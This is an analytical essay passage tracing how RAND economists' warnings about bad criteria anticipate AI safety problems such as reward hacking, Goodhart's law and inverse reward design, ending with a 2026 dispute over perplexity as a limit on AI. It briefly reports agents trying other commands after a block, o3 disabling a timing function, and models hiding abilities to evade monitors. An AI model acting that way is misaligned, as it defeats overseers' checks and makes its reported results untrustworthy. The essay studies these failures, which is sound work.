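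AI researchers have added something substantial about omitted variables. McKean's delivery department looked for the cheapest 48-hour service, a test that leaves out the condition of the parts. If packing costs anything, the cheapest method that passes the test uses none. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a 2014 comment for the website Edge that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this. McKean knew that omissions could make an analysis worse than flipping coins, but he gave no conditions under which harder optimization would increase the damage.

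The closest match is Hitch's warning to analysts about criteria that have to be "repeatedly hedged by constraints" to stop them giving absurd results. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the same pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". If programmers forbid one bad plan but leave the goal alone, the system will tend to find the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Hitch's analyst moves from keeping ships in harbour to dense screens in this way, and the Qwen agents did the same when they tried other commands after developers blocked their route to GitHub. Both men concluded that a growing list of constraints is a reason to distrust the goal. Yudkowsky was more worried about the later plans, because a more capable system would search more widely and might find ones that no programmer would recognize as bad.

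McKean also warned that research could make a department more efficient by its own test "yet decrease the firm's efficiency". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. They say they want to avoid negative externalities, the economists' term for harm that falls on others. McKean used the same idea when he compared the costs a department imposes on other departments to coal smoke. But the firm he described had a headquarters that could in principle work out the harm and charge for it, and other departments that would complain, while a robot may be trained without anyone to represent the vase's owner.

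### Machines that act and machines that learn

RAND's optimization produced studies that a client could reject, as the Air Force rejected Paxson's bomber. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the scores change the system's behaviour directly. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, a run of a million answers will reward the exploit about 1,000 times before anyone has to approve the result.

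This difference has exceptions on both sides. McKean's foreman, who tries to minimize rejected parts, acts on his criterion every day without sending a study to anyone, and a programmer can read an AI system's proposed code and reject it. The important factor is whether, and how often, someone who knows the real objective checks the result before it takes effect. Even a client's check may not help, since the dense-screen plan would pass a casual review.

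The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was outside RAND, did raise the problem of machines that act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in 1960, the same year as Hitch and McKean's book, he considered machines that work too fast for people to interfere once they have started. He said that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. Wiener came much closer than Hitch and McKean to the modern worry about AI, but he had far less to say about how people choose a bad purpose.

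RAND's analysts also had no account of a machine that learns its goal. In all their examples somebody has written the criterion down, even if carelessly, so an analyst can read it and object. Nobody wrote down the criterion that an X-ray model follows when it has learned to recognize hospitals. The closest McKean's lecture comes to this problem is his remark that philosophers urge us to question the ends "implicit in our behavior", but he was talking about people examining themselves.

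Learning machines already existed by then. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that adjusted its own formula for judging positions. But Samuel had fixed the aim of winning, so the program learned a proximate criterion. Sociology has a better precedent for learned goals. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton described officials who start by following rules as a means and come to value the rules for their own sake. That resembles o3 looking for answer files that weren't there. The comparison is limited, because Merton could ask officials what they were trying to do and had some idea of how people form habits.

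### People who game the measure

Hitch and McKean's early papers mostly concern honest mistakes. A department uses the wrong test because it can't see the rest of the firm, and would presumably use a better one if shown it. McKean's discussion of clothing allowances is a partial exception because it concerns incentives, but the soldiers in it only respond to prices. They don't cheat the system, for example by selling their boots and reporting them stolen.

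William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at RAND and in McNamara's Pentagon, identified this gap in 1968 in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. He wrote that the dominant approach to public administration supplied analysis to bureaucrats who, "for whatever reason, want to be efficient", but did not explain when an official's personal aims would be consistent with an efficient bureau.

The body count is therefore a better guide than the early RAND papers to the more elaborate kinds of reward hacking. A battalion commander who invented 250 enemy dead corrupted the record, as o3 did when it disabled the function that timed its program. Troops who shot farmers raised the number by killing more people. In both cases the people involved could tell that they weren't serving the purpose of the measure. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the commander wanted a promotion before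 anyone asked him for a body count, while an AI model may have acquired its tendency to cheat from the rewards.

Some AI failures are also closer to the errors Hitch described than to the deception in Vietnam. ChatGPT started mentioning goblins without anyone having to deceive anyone, because training followed the reward model's scores, much as an analyst with a bad criterion follows his calculations.

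### Did RAND influence AI safety?

Despite the strong resemblance, there is little sign that AI researchers got their ideas from RAND. Hitch and McKean don't seem to appear in the standard works on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses Goodhart's law, and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) draws on Wiener and the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Some obscure paper may well cite Hitch, but that would not make him a source of the field's ideas.

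AI and operations research had the chance to exchange ideas early on. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built one of the first AI programs with RAND's computers, published *Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research* in the journal that had carried Hitch's article. They explained that existing methods suited problems with a well-defined objective function, and they hoped that computers using rules of thumb could handle the rest. AI researchers adopted much from operations research, including methods for planning a sequence of decisions, but they were much less interested in how to choose the objective.

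Russell similarly complains that AI, operations research, economics and control theory share a "standard model", in which people supply an objective from outside and the machine or method optimizes it. In operations research, this usually means finding a policy that maximizes a sum of rewards. His description seems fair to the textbooks, but not to Hitch and McKean, who objected to the same habit and failed to change it. Hitch had told operations researchers in the 1950s that the choice of criterion was the weakest link in their work, and McKean said that nobody was going to hand a researcher the right criteria "on a platter".

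The ideas that did reach AI safety came largely from management, monetary economics and the evaluation of social programmes. V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) is the closest in time to the RAND work. Ridgway mentioned operations research as one reason for the growing enthusiasm for numbers. He described an employment office that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, which gave them little reason to spend time finding anyone a job. He argued that using several measures, or one composite score, could also distort people's work. Hitch's complaint was about analysts, whereas Ridgway wrote about the employees being measured.

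Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) is entirely about incentives. In one of his examples, American soldiers in the Second World War had a personal reason to win because they went home when the war was won. Soldiers in Vietnam went home when their tours of duty ended, so their best plan was to stay alive until then. This failure differs from the body count, which affected officers more than privates, but both come from what the Army rewarded.

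Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he stated his law in 1975. The Bank had relied on a statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but it broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. The popular version, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

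Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it is meant to monitor. The body count was one of his examples.

AI researchers now use "Goodhart's law" for much more than Goodhart described. His regularity failed because people changed their behaviour. In the harbour example, nobody changes their behaviour. The analyst searches too far, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call an extremal failure. So one important part of what is now called Goodhart's law is closer to Hitch's argument than to Goodhart's. Hitch made his argument two decades before Goodhart, but he seems to have had no part in naming the law.

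Manheim took his doctorate at RAND's graduate school, so Hitch and McKean could have influenced him indirectly. But his taxonomy starts from Goodhart's law, and there is no need to assume that he drew on their work. Anyone who searches hard for the best score on an imperfect measure is likely to run into these problems, and several groups did so independently.

### Treating the objective as evidence

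McKean ended his lecture by telling researchers and clients to "keep probing into higher-level objectives and criteria". The AI method closest to this advice is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and colleagues. Their system treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, whereas an ordinary system optimizes the reward as written.

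Let s be the stated reward, r the intended one and E the training environment. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that work well in training:

P(s | r, E) ∝ exp(β V(s, r, E))

Here V is the value, judged by r, of the behaviour that s would produce in E, and β is how reliably designers pick good rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of r from s.

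In one of their examples, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which was not on the training map. Suppose the designer's reward discourages grass. If the designer really dislikes grass, avoiding it is worth 10 in training and seeking it out is worth 4. If the designer likes grass, those values are reversed. With β = 1 and only these two rewards to choose from, the stated reward makes it about 400 times as likely that the designer dislikes grass as that the designer likes it. But the reward gives no evidence about lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way in training whatever the designer thought of lava. The robot should therefore stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

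Uncertainty about the value of lava won't by itself keep a robot out of it. If the robot assigns equal probabilities to lava being worth +10 and −10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximizes the average will take a shortcut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot give extra weight to the bad possibilities when planning, so it went around.

Wohlstetter had reasoned similarly about the radiation limit for the nuclear-powered bomber, asking what situation the limit was written for and whether the Air Force had to be in that situation. Inverse reward design turns this question into a calculation. It also directly addresses Hitch's "authorititis", or letting the customer choose the criterion.

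An analyst has a great advantage over the 2017 method because he can go back and ask what the objective means. The method infers what it can from a single stated reward, though related work by the same researchers lets a machine learn from what people do next. The robot must also recognize lava as something new, so the calculation will not help if its sensors or categories lump lava with dirt. Likewise, even if Wohlstetter's colleagues had doubted the Air Force's stated objective, they would still have needed to think of Soviet bombers.

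### A yardstick for limiting AI

People still choose criteria by hand, as a public dispute in late 2026 shows. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a number that AI developers could use to compare their models and set shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, stated the larger aim, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

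Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is pretraining. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

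An obvious problem is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) (David Manheim, of the Goodhart taxonomy) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token will be 0.69 and 0.56, and the second company will look much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

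On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit. McKean would have recognized a limit based on loss as a good criterion applied to the wrong problem.

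The first drawback is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit between theirs would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

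The index is Anthropic's own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's graph showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models had obviously improved a great deal in the almost three years between them. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may have affected the comparison, and the company admitted testing on a small amount of text. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed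 of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that it would hold, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

That doubt leads to another drawback Kaplan sees. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. McKean's office that judged itself by letters per typist had the same reason to hire too many clerks, since its measure didn't count them, but in AI the uncounted input may also be the more dangerous one.

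Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could game the number while giving up almost nothing. A company near a limit would, unusually, want its model to look worse. In a hypothetical case, a model gives the right token a probability of 60 per cent and a single rival 40 per cent, for a loss of 0.51. If its developer flattens these to 52 and 48, the loss rises to 0.65, but the model's first choice stays the same, and anyone who knows about the change can reverse it.

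In a comment on the November post, Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but granted that deliberate sabotage would be trivial. Both can be right, because perplexity is hard to distort by accident, which is valuable to a researcher, but a limit has to work on companies with a motive to get around it. The companies would also report their own figures, like battalion commanders, so outsiders would at least need to run the test themselves.

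Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start, so the critics were partly attacking a position that nobody held. He also argued openly for his criterion and published data that could help competitors, unlike Hitch's analyst, who takes the first measure that comes to mind. The two sides actually disagree about how much they would need to rely on the other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

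Hitch's warning about constraints applies less to Kaplan's additions, because they do more than block particular absurd results. If the purpose of a limit is to keep AI from advancing beyond people's ability to supervise it, then a model's ability to evade monitoring or speed up research is much more relevant than its ability to predict text. Those abilities are also harder to measure, because a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that skill during a test, and nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of a research result is due to AI.

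Kaplan suggested combining these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones. Stein-Perlman also preferred delays, along with caps on computing power. A delay doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, and an inspector could check it against dated records. But a fixed delay is the same length for harmless and dangerous models, so somebody would still have to decide when the wait had been long enough.
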